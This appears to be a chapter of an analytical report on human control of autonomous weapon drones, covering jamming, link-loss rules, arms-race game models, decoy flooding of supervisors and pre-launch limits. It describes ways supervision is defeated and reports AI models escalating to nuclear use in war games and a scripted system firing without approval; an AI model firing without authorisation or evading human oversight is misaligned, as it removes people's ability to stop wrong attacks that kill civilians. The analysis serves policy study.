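In its announcement of the live-fire test at Camp Blanding, Auterion (2026) quotes Meier as saying that the aim is for "decision-to-impact" to happen "faster than the enemy can react". This also leaves the operator less time to react. If the drones arrive four seconds after the order and the operator notices a mistake after three, a veto would have to reach them and take effect within one second.

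Meier says that drones with Auterion's technology have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that hundreds of attacks used automatic target recognition. According to RTVI, he also says that a person must currently confirm any target the software selects, although a system without this step is technically possible. The figures come from the manufacturer and don't show how long people took to confirm targets or how often they refused.

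### How jamming cuts the link

The time budget above assumes working radio links. An FPV drone usually needs two, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that carries video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and a link fails when its receiver can no longer pick the signal out of the noise.

A jammer near the target has an advantage over a distant operator because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres from it, the jammer's noise reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly as the operator's signal, because (10,000 m ÷ 100 m)² = 10,000. Halfway through the flight, the two would have been about equally strong. The command link is therefore most likely to fail near the target, where the operator would have the clearest view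 and the last chance to stop the attack.

In 2022, Russia mainly mounted its jammers on trucks. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of 2023 both sides had jammers weighing 1 to 30 kilograms, small enough for a single vehicle or soldier to carry. Hills and buildings also disrupt the link between drone and operator, because a drone that dives behind one loses its line of sight.

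Frequency hopping is a partial defense against jamming. The operator's transmitter and the drone switch channels in an agreed order, so anyone jamming the link without knowing that order must spread their power across all the channels. With 100 channels, each gets only 1 percent of the noise. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds that interference with control links has not stopped Ukraine from using small drones, but that video remains an acute weakness for both sides. This undermines supervision, because an operator who can send commands but can't see the target may not know whether to stop the attack.

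Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let software fly the last stretch. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian pilots can lock a drone onto a target and let it fly the last few hundred metres alone. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, says that short-range quadcopters got such guidance on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones got it in 2026. From spring 2026, the fixed-wing drones repeatedly attacked Russian supply convoys in a zone about 150 miles deep.

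With a lock-on guidance module, the operator can still choose the target before losing contact, so the module need not weaken human approval. But if the link fails several kilometres earlier, the operator has nothing to lock onto, and the army must give up the attack or let software choose the target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control.

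How often they do so is unclear. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) found that systems in Ukraine typically didn't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues still described human operators as controlling lethal decisions. Some pilots also distrusted the technology. One from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground.

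Armies can also give up the link on purpose. The Ukrainian developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test attack by ten autonomous drones that reportedly took place near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and became public in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their own communications link before they searched for targets. Ukraine has not confirmed the test and officially doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. If the account is right, jamming may have led developers to build the capability, but it didn't force anyone to use it that day.

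### Cables and relays

A drone can avoid radio jamming altogether by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable that carries commands and video. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can break off the attack at the last moment. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian fibre-optic drones usually reach 10 to 25 kilometres, and some reports mention 50 or even 65. Russia expanded production from November 2024, which shows that an army under heavy jamming can keep a person in the loop instead of turning to autonomy.

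The wire makes drones heavier, slower and harder to control. A 50-kilometre spool used to cost about $300 and now costs about $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent, while a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. The higher price could push armies towards autonomous guidance even where a wire would work, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* suggests that such guidance may already be the cheaper way to get past jamming.

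Fibre also works better for one pilot flying one drone than for a swarm. Ten drones need ten cables, which could snag when the drones change places. No cable in use is nearly long enough to span the 150-mile zone where Ukraine's fixed-wing drones hunt convoys.

Relays can extend the range of communication. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a test in which an aircraft flying high above the others passed messages between the ground and attack drones that the ground station might not reach directly. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia uses mesh networks for long-range drone communications, with each machine forwarding messages for its neighbours. Russia and Ukraine have also both used satellite links, although Kostiuk and colleagues warn that Ukraine depends heavily on a single provider, Starlink.

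A relay helps because it shortens the last radio hop. A relay 1 kilometre from the drone delivers a signal 100 times as strong as an equally powerful transmitter at the operator's position 10 kilometres away. A jammer of the same power would match the relay's signal from 1 kilometre away, but from 100 metres its signal would be 100 times as strong. The relay is also an attractive target, because its loss can cut off many drones at once.

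These methods weaken the claim that jamming makes human approval impossible. They work best for short flights, small groups and targets with no jammer nearby. An army can't count on any of them for a large swarm deep in enemy territory, so it has to decide in advance what the drones will do without a link.

### When the link fails

A drone that loses contact can follow a pre-programmed plan, return home or continue with its last instructions. A developer quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* says a drone that loses its satellite navigation signal can either go home or fly on through the jamming until the signal returns.

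If attacking drones hold fire whenever they lose contact with their supervisor, the enemy can protect any target by putting a jammer next to it. If they continue and choose targets themselves, jamming removes human supervision, and civilians near the target bear much of the risk. An army could also let a drone continue only if a person had already approved its target.

Suppose an army sends out 100 drones and each proposes one attack. As in the earlier examples, 10 percent of the proposals are wrong, and the supervisor refuses 70 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones. Jamming cuts off 20 drones before the supervisor has decided and 40 afterward, while the other 40 stay connected throughout. The table gives the expected totals for ten such missions.

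| Rule for drones that lose contact | Wrong attacks | Correct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming, for comparison | 30 | 855 |
| Always break off | 12 | 342 |
| Continue only against an approved target | 24 | 684 |
| Continue, and attack without approval if necessary | 44 | 864 |

The army loses 60 percent of its correct attacks if every drone breaks off and none if every drone continues, but continuing increases wrong attacks by almost half. Under the middle rule, a person has still approved every attack, and the army keeps 80 percent of the correct attacks it would have made without jamming. This assumes that the drones stay locked onto the right objects and that nothing important changes after the approval.

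How well the middle rule works depends on how early the jamming starts. If 80 of the 100 drones lost contact before the supervisor could decide, the rule would allow at most 171 correct attacks in ten missions. Letting every drone continue would produce 891 correct attacks and 86 wrong ones. The supervisor would then stop only 14 percent of the machine's errors, despite catching 70 percent of those that reached the screen. A commander would feel strong pressure to let the drones continue even though supervision had almost disappeared.

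The original 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adopted something close to the middle rule. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed machines to ensure that a machine would not select and attack new targets by itself if it lost contact. The question of what to do when contact is lost did not apply to the later V2Us, which carried no modem.

In a guide republished by the Modern War Institute (2025), Jules Hurst suggests a sensible test: software that identifies objects should run unsupervised only if the likely harm from a mistake is small compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can limit the risk in other ways. Interceptors over an empty stretch of sea could pass this test, but a swarm looking for trucks in a town would fail it.

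Holding fire also carries risks. A drone that breaks off an attack still carries a warhead and needs somewhere to land or crash. An interceptor that holds fire may let an attack drone reach a barracks. Engineers can separate the rules for flying and attacking, so a swarm could find its way around jammers by itself but still wait for permission to attack. In an American test called Green Wolf, described by the Ukrainian outlet GSMinfo, drones detected an unknown radio source and rerouted the aircraft behind them without an operator. They used no weapons.

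### Ships that fire under a human veto

Navies have had to make some decisions very quickly for decades. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, is a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it selects a target, assesses the threat and fires by itself, while a person can intervene or abort, according to the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, so nobody could study a picture and approve each burst. The crew makes the more important decision earlier, when it switches on automatic mode.

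Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects radars, computers and longer-range missiles. Its crew can require a person's approval for each shot or let the system fire automatically at tracks that match criteria set in advance. The US Army has also used a land version of Phalanx to defend bases against rockets and mortar shells.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly cite these systems as a precedent, but the people supervising them have a much easier job than the supervisor of an attacking swarm. They defend a ship or base whose surroundings they know, and they can usually recognise a target because it is flying fast towards them. Few civilians have any reason to be in its path. The crew can switch on automatic fire for a few dangerous minutes and then switch it off. They are also on the same ship or base as the weapon, so an enemy jammer can't easily cut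 their connection to it.

Even under these conditions, automated weapons make mistakes. In February 1991, a Phalanx on the American frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy chaff and hit the battleship USS Missouri. An attacking swarm would encounter many more objects that it must not hit, and its remote supervisor would have to oversee it by radio.

People also make mistakes in these conditions, even when they have more than five seconds. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and got no reply to their radio warnings. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The captain approved the attack, and two missiles destroyed the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

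The Navy's investigation found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, roughly ten times the decision window in the truck example. The ship's recordings showed that the airliner had been climbing the whole time.

The Vincennes case shows that a human decision can arrive in time and still be disastrously wrong. The ship's displays gave an aircraft's altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare successive readings during a gunfight. An arrow showing the direction might have helped them more than another minute to decide. The case doesn't show that Aegis would have done better without people. Its decision would have depended on the criteria in its software, and the Patriot's software made a similar mistake with a British Tornado in 2003.

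## Whether an automated adversary forces the supervisor out

An army could have alert supervisors, clear video and enough time for each decision, and still remove the supervisors because an opponent without them keeps winning. The argument that armies will do this has five steps:

1. Automation makes the opponent faster.
2. The faster side tends to win engagements.
3. Waiting for a person's approval costs speed.
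4. The lost speed does an army more harm than the errors that approval prevents.
5. Each side therefore drops approval, even if it would rather keep it.

In Mind Matters' *Marks*, Robert J. Marks, a specialist in swarm intelligence, compares a battle between swarms to a gunfight in which the slower gunslinger usually dies. Drones in such a battle may have to react within milliseconds, which no person can do.

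Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that militaries could enter an "arms race in speed" and automate decisions they would rather leave to people. He quoted Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions, but faster.

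Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, also expect speed to push armies towards full autonomy. They think this would cause an arms race and make crises more dangerous, so they want a ban, whereas Marks wants the American swarm to fire first.

### What automation speeds up

An army that keeps human approval can still automate everything else, so dropping approval saves only the time that approval takes. That may be a small part of the total time automation saves.

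The American air campaign against Iran shows how much a military can speed up while people still officially make the final decisions. According to an intelligence official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, image-recognition software raised the number of targets processed per day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude to the Maven system raised it to 5,000. But American forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. These figures may not be directly comparable. Human approval could have contributed to the gap, but so could a shortage of aircraft, bombs or targets worth hitting, which removing the supervisors would not fix.

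An opponent also has to acquire an automated force, and Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes how slow this can be. In 2023, the Pentagon promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator program. By the August 2025 deadline, the program had delivered only hundreds of drones, mostly Switchblades that cost about $100,000 each. Two officials involved blamed bureaucracy, and American factories also depend on China for batteries and other parts. Adopting a new way of fighting may also be slow, since the US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test.

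Steckler also says that all uncrewed systems in Ukraine still need at least one pilot. That is true of most drones there, but it seems too sweeping given the Russian V2Us that carried no modem. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026.

Slow adoption gives supervisors more time but doesn't secure their role. Steckler expects a total war with a major power to remove most of the barriers to adoption, though factories and training would still take time to catch up. Some projects already move quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a contract for its LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

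Most of these barriers also slow the purchase of capable drones, but not necessarily the removal of the person who supervises them. Altmann and Sauer point out that a single checkbox in the software may be the only difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one.

### When the faster side wins

Marks's gunslinger analogy works well only if the first shot usually hits. Suppose two shooters take turns until one hits the other, and the faster one fires first.

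| Faster shooter's chance of a hit | Slower shooter's chance of a hit | Faster shooter wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 30% | 30% | 59% |
| 30% | 60% | 42% |
| 30%, with two shots per turn | 60% | 63% |

The faster of two accurate shooters nearly always wins. Speed matters much less when both are inaccurate, and a slower shooter whose shots hit twice as often then has the better odds. But the faster shooter regains the advantage if it fires twice for each shot the slower one fires. Work's fast machines with bad judgement could therefore win or lose, depending on how fast they are and how bad their judgement is.

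Fights between swarms come closest to this duel. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous drones to have a decisive advantage in air combat, because a remotely controlled drone must wait for a signal to travel to a person and back. In 2021, General John Murray, then in charge of modernising the US Army, asked an audience at West Point whether a person could make 100 separate decisions about which machines to engage. A person clearly could not do this if 100 drones arrived together.

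However, most drone attacks aren't duels. A parked supply truck doesn't shoot back, and it will usually still be there if the drone arrives 15 seconds later. Even a side that loses many duels can make up for some of its losses by building more drones. Suppose a supervised swarm loses two drones for every one it destroys, and the opponent loses 5,000 drones a month. The supervised side must then replace 10,000 a month, 5,000 more than its opponent. At $1,000 each, the extra drones cost $5 million a month. A country at war might well pay that to keep its supervisors, provided it can build the drones. Steckler reports that Ukraine already uses about 9,000 a day.

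Extra drones help less if a slow decision means losing an air base or a warship. The second step of the argument is therefore much stronger for defending something valuable than for hunting trucks.

A military can also win engagements without winning the war. Steckler notes that faster targeting in Iran had not brought the United States strategic success, and compares the campaign with the bombing of Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of progress.

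### What approval costs and what it prevents

In the earlier example of a drone approaching a truck, human approval takes about 17 seconds. If the drone flies 20 kilometres at 40 metres a second, the trip takes more than eight minutes. Hovering for 17 seconds would make it about 3 percent longer, and the drone would lose no time if it kept flying while the operator decided. But a fight between swarms could be over in less than 17 seconds.

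An opinion article in The Cipher Brief (2026) makes a strong case for machine speed, but similarly limits it to decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence settles the outcome. Its best evidence comes from computer security. Attackers took an average of about a year to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw around 2021, but less than a day by 2026, so a person who spends a day reviewing each repair may now be too late. The case for skipping the review is weaker for drones, because a bad strike kills people, while a bad repair usually breaks a network.

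Whether the time saved is worth the extra errors depends partly on whom the errors hit, because an army may stop using a weapon that attacks its own side. Altmann and Sauer say that autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene, which gives militaries an incentive to keep people in the chain of decisions. Scharre argues in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the loss of trust after the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 did even more damage than the shootdowns themselves, as commanders all but stopped using the system.

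The software that fits on a small drone still makes many errors. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models for small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Drones also have to see through smoke and dust well enough to tell a working tank from one that another drone has already destroyed. Even Marks says that a weapon must do what its designers intended "and no more", which he thinks requires extensive testing and expert users.

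Civilian deaths may influence the decision much less. An army that doesn't care about them has fewer reasons to keep a supervisor. Altmann and Sauer expect less scrupulous forces to find crude autonomous weapons easy to build, so the side with the worst software could be the first to stop requiring human approval.

### A two-player model

The fifth step depends on how each side reacts to the other. A small game can illustrate this, although its numbers are invented.

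Two equal armies each decide whether to keep human supervision. Let v be what an army gains by being faster than its opponent, and also what it loses by being slower. Let c be the cost of an army's own unsupervised errors. (In the filter formula, c meant the catch rate.)

| | B keeps supervision | B drops supervision |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps supervision | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −v, B gets v − c |
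| A drops supervision | A gets v − c, B gets −v | A gets −c, B gets −c |

Suppose v is 10 and c is 4. If B keeps supervision, A gets 6 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If B drops supervision, A gets −4 by dropping it too and −10 by keeping it. A does better without supervision in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop supervision and get −4 each, although they would have got 0 each if both had kept it.

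If c is 15 instead, each army loses more by dropping supervision than it gains from the extra speed, whatever the other side does, so both keep supervision without an agreement.

The value of speed may also depend on the opponent. Two supervised swarms fight at a pace people can roughly follow, so extra speed might bring a gain of only 2. A supervised defence against an unsupervised swarm could lose the base it protects, a loss of 10. If an army loses c = 4 by dropping supervision, it does better to keep supervision while its opponent does and to drop it once its opponent has. It is then stable for both armies to keep supervision or for both to drop it, and if both start with supervision, it lasts until one drops it or is believed to have done so.

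A does better to drop supervision if it thinks the chance that B has already done so is greater than (4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 25 percent. A could therefore be 70 percent sure that B still has supervisors and remove its own anyway. B might respond by doing the same, which would seem to prove A's suspicion right.

Mistakes of this kind are likely because outsiders can't see the checkbox. Long-term rivals could each promise to keep supervision for as long as the other does, but they would need a way to detect a broken promise. In Ukraine, investigators have had to infer a drone's autonomy from the lack of antennas in its wreckage.

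The game assumes that two automated armies suffer only from their own separate errors. Altmann and Sauer think the armies' machines could also trigger each other. During a crisis, a swarm might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket launch and respond, and the opposing swarm might respond to that within a fraction of a second. They cite two online booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million before one seller stepped in. No authority can suspend a war the way stock exchanges can suspend trading when algorithms cause a crash.

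This danger can lead one side to drop supervision while the other keeps it. If v is 10, c is 4 and fighting between two unsupervised swarms lowers each side's payoff by another 8, both get −12 when both drop supervision. An army facing an unsupervised opponent is then better off keeping its supervisors, which gives it −10. But an army whose opponent still has supervisors gains 6 by dropping its own. Each side therefore wants to be the one that automates, and to convince the other that it won't back down.

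Better machines lower c and so weaken the case for keeping supervisors. In the earlier example, a machine proposes 1,000 attacks and its supervisor catches 70 percent of the wrong ones. Removing the supervisor adds 70 wrong attacks if 10 percent of the proposals are wrong, but only 35 if 5 percent are. An army that would accept 50 extra wrong attacks in return for more speed would therefore keep the supervisor at the 10 percent error rate and remove the supervisor at 5 percent. If the machine improves from the first rate to the second, wrong attacks rise from 30 to 50, even though the machine makes half as many mistakes.

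Real armies can also make this choice separately for each task, which the game doesn't allow. Navies already let guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, because the benefit of speed there far outweighs the harm from errors. When a swarm is looking for trucks in a town, errors probably do more harm than speed does good. Defence against another swarm seems closest to the version of the game with two stable outcomes, so it is where a false belief about the enemy could do the most damage.

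### How people choose in a crisis

Fear of losing quickly can push leaders to remove the human supervisor as much as actually being slower than the adversary can. Michael Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* examines this fear. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, one of his main points is that fighting at machine speed can bring a faster victory but also a quicker defeat. Leaders who expect a quick defeat may hand decisions to machines in advance because they don't think they will have time to make them later.

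However, Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that this pressure won't necessarily force the supervisor out, because militaries want weapons that work and dislike giving up control over them. Leaders also want to decide whether a conflict escalates. Scharre gives a practical reason for keeping this control. A commander can tell a crew to defend itself without starting a war and trust the crew to work out what that means, but software may not apply such an order in the same way.

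Horowitz also thinks people tend to overestimate a new technology at first. Later they may underestimate it, which he calls a "trust gap". In the game above, each army acts on its own estimate of c. An army could therefore drop supervision too early, during a wave of enthusiasm, or keep it after its machines had become more reliable than its supervisors.

His article is mainly about nuclear weapons. He argues that countries confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to automate in dangerous ways. Something similar could apply to drones. An air force with spare aircraft in hardened shelters has less to fear from a surprise swarm than one with all its bombers parked in the open, so a slower defence is less risky for it.

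War games offer some evidence of what people do under this pressure. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known game. Its players acted out a future conflict in which China was the strongest power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions would lead to machine-speed escalation.

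Fukuda (2020), writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, describes the main moves:

1. Japan and the United States held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
2. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
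4. Japan and the United States sent submarine hunters. China shot down uncrewed ones.
5. The allies sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

RAND concluded from a wargame that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve, so an army might switch off human approval to frighten an opponent even when it doesn't need the speed. Japan and the United States left most decisions to people and mostly sent machines into danger. This made them less likely to escalate, but it let China decide when the conflict would escalate.

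That result fits the race argument well but is weak evidence for it. The game was exploratory, and other players might have behaved differently. In Fukuda's account, two of the main causes of escalation were a blockade that the Americans didn't understand and the belief that sinking uncrewed machines was a minor step. A slower Chinese AI could have caused both problems. The game also didn't measure whether supervised drones lost individual fights to unsupervised ones.

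A more recent game, run by Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, suggests the opposite. Policy specialists played senior Chinese generals during a crisis over Taiwan. Journalist Joshua Keating, who took part, writes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) that the players could turn on an AI system that coordinated the defences of all their ships and had been 95 percent accurate in tests. Every group turned it on but required a person to approve each use of force, however dangerous the crisis became.

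These players may have had a good reason that would no longer apply once a war began. In a tense standoff, one wrong shot could start a war between nuclear powers, so a 5 percent error rate is frightening. Once the two fleets are firing at each other, another wrong shot changes less, and a slow defence can lose a ship. In terms of the two-player game, c falls and v rises on the first day of fighting. The players were also in a conference room, facing imaginary missiles.

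The players had required human approval to fire, but in the game's script the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship without it, killing several people. An approval requirement protects people only if the software cannot fire without that approval.

Researchers also run war games with AI models as the players. Kenneth Payne of King's College London found that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes a different set of games, in which the AI players avoided war until the designers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. Each version had only a few runs, so it's unclear whether that instruction or something else in the design made the difference. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie point out that these games provide information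 about the models rather than about people. The games therefore can't show whether a frightened commander would remove a supervisor.

### Attacks on the supervisor

An opponent can also make supervision ineffective even if no one chooses to abandon it. It can give the supervisor too much to check, supply false information, or cut the link, for example by jamming it.

Flooding is probably the simplest tactic. Suppose a swarm proposes 90 attacks an hour, nine of them on civilian vehicles. Its supervisor can check at most 90 an hour, catches 70 percent of the wrong ones and refuses 5 percent of the correct ones. The enemy then puts out enough plywood decoy trucks to add 180 proposals an hour. The supervisor can now check only a third of the proposals and can't tell in advance which ones matter.

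| Each hour | Attacks on civilian vehicles | Attacks on real military targets |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 2.7 | 77 |
| Decoys, supervisor on the loop | 6.9 | 80 |
| Decoys, supervisor in the loop | 0.9 | 26 |

With the supervisor on the loop, attacks on civilian vehicles more than double, and the swarm wastes at least 120 attacks an hour on plywood decoys. The official policy hasn't changed, but the catch rate for civilian vehicles has fallen from 70 to 23 percent. With the supervisor in the loop, unchecked attack proposals expire, so the decoys protect two-thirds of the enemy's real trucks.

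Flooding the supervisor with decoys also strengthens the case for removing the supervisor. Before the decoys were released, removal would have added 6.3 attacks an hour on civilian vehicles. Afterward, removing an on-the-loop supervisor adds only 2.1, because the supervisor was stopping so few. Removing the approval requirement from an in-the-loop swarm would roughly triple its attacks on real targets. A commander who looked only at these numbers could conclude that the supervisor was the problem.

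Both sides in Ukraine already use inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat, according to Steckler. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Software could make such tricks much harder for a supervisor to handle. A RAND study described in ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* proposes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct swarms of decoys to hide an army's real forces.

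Some tricks fool only the machine. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, but a human guard would probably have noticed them. An enemy that knows a person must approve each attack has a reason to fool the person as well. It could paint a missile launcher to look like a delivery van, so that the supervisor refuses a correct proposal to attack it. After a few such refusals, the supervisor may start to approve attacks on vans, including real delivery vans.

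An army can defend against flooding by adding supervisors or by using software to remove likely decoys before they reach the screen. Screening software is cheaper than extra people, but it prevents the supervisor from seeing some proposals. If it lets a swarm attack "obvious" tanks without review so that the supervisor can concentrate on doubtful cases, no person checks the mistakes it makes with the highest confidence.

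Supervision can also fade because the machine performs well. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre describes how this could happen to commanders. They might begin by reviewing every plan an AI produces, find that its plans are better than their own, and gradually trust it more. They would still press a button to approve the plans, even as their supervision faded.

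The Cipher Brief article argues that the worst arrangement is a supervisor who approves everything, because that person slows the weapon down without making it safer. It compares such supervisors to the American "digital escorts" whom Microsoft hired to enter changes to government computer systems on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts often didn't understand the changes. The article recommends slowing or narrowing the system until a person can review its decisions properly, or else admitting that it is autonomous and designing other controls.

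## Whether limits set before launch can replace approval of each attack

When nobody has time to check each attack, a commander can still set limits before launch on where, for how long and how many times a swarm may attack, what kinds of target it may hit, and when it must return. People can set these limits without hurry, but they do so before anyone has seen the targets.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, sorts the possible controls into three groups. People can restrict the weapon itself, for example by target type, area and time. They can control its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out, and they can watch the weapon and step in. Limits set before launch belong to the first group, but how well they work depends heavily on control of the surroundings.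 People who switch on an autonomous weapon don't know which object it will attack, or exactly where and when, so they need to know what else might be there.

### One mission with five limits

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft photographs tanks in a wood at 9:30. At 10:00, a commander sends ten drones, four of which carry one warhead each.

| | Fixed before launch | Left to the machines |
|---|---|---|
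| Area | Four square kilometres of woodland, except a strip along the road | The exact place of each attack |
| Time | 10:10 to 10:30 | The moment of each attack |
| Target type | Tanks and armoured artillery | Whether a particular shape is a tank |
| Number | At most four attacks | Which four vehicles, and in what order |
| Return | If the battery falls to 30 percent or a drone can't confirm its position | Whether either has happened |

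At 10:14, one drone's software gives a shape under the trees a score of 92 for "tank", just above the commander's minimum of 90. The software confirms that the shape is inside the boundary and that the swarm has attacks left, and the nearest armed drone dives without anyone having looked at the picture. By 10:27, the swarm has made its fourth attack, and the other drones fly home although two more tanks are in view.

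If nobody can intervene after launch, humans are out of the loop for this swarm, however carefully the commander chose the limits. The commander also has to weigh the likely harm to civilians once, for all four attacks together. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack in the legal sense begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers everything in the area that fits the target type. Others think it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. On the first view, a person does decide on the attack, but that decision has to cover everything the swarm might find.

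The limits can also fail. A drone with a false satellite position, like those Ukraine says Russia diverted into Latvia, could leave its permitted area while its navigation system places it inside. A limit of four attacks requires the drones to share a count of their attacks, and jamming can block those messages. Sending only four warheads would enforce the limit more reliably.

### A Swedish drone picks a vehicle

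In January 2026, a drone in Sweden chose a vehicle and struck it within limits that people had set. The defence company BAE Systems Bofors was demonstrating ALMA, a cheap loitering munition (a drone that searches an area until it finds a target), with software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds and completed the mission in under 320 seconds.

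The drone selected its target, but people had already decided what it should look for. They had set the mission's parameters, which directed it to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a map that people had drawn. Someone pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over. The drone then detected and located possible targets, ranked the engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

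Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such software works in its account of a strike demonstration at −18°C, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test. It lists the target types as missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles.

1. An image-recognition model labels the objects in each camera frame, which takes about 30 milliseconds.
2. The software estimates each object's position from its apparent size and averages the estimates from several frames. The averages came within one or two metres of the true position.
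3. It ranks the objects by a weighted score, using criteria that people can set for the mission. If a higher-priority target appears, the drone can react without asking anyone.
4. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking.
5. When it finds the target again, it steers towards it and corrects its course 30 to 50 times a second.

The second step works only if the label is right, because the software uses the label to determine the object's real size. If an armoured vehicle 3 metres wide spans 30 pixels in the image, and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, the vehicle is 1,000 × 3 ÷ 30 = 100 metres away. A car 2 metres wide would span the same 30 pixels at 67 metres. Software that mistook the car for the armoured vehicle would place it 33 metres too far away, which could put it on the wrong side of a boundary.

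These accounts don't give an error rate or the number of flights, and they don't describe any civilian traffic or attempts to fool the drone. Scaleout says that heavy fog challenged its detection models, and its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, warns in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert won't work well in a city. Only one aircraft ran the full sequence, so the demonstration didn't test whether a group can share a limit on attacks. Scaleout advertises that the drone needs no continuous radio link, but the standby pilot would have needed one to take over. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence of how safe the limits would be with no pilot in reserve.

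### What limits can do better than a supervisor

Limits set before launch do not depend on a radio link, fast human reactions or attention to each drone, and the same boundary can apply to four drones or 400. Live supervision, however, can require many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's proposed formula of one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. By that formula, 20 drones with one warhead each would need 41 people, which would defeat much of the purpose of a swarm.

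Limits can also prevent more errors than a supervisor catches, because they can keep drones out of places where they would make many. For example, if the software recognises 90 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks, it would make more of these mistakes where there are more civilian vehicles.

| Place | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Correct proposals | Wrong proposals |
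|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 10 |
| Wood | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0.2 |

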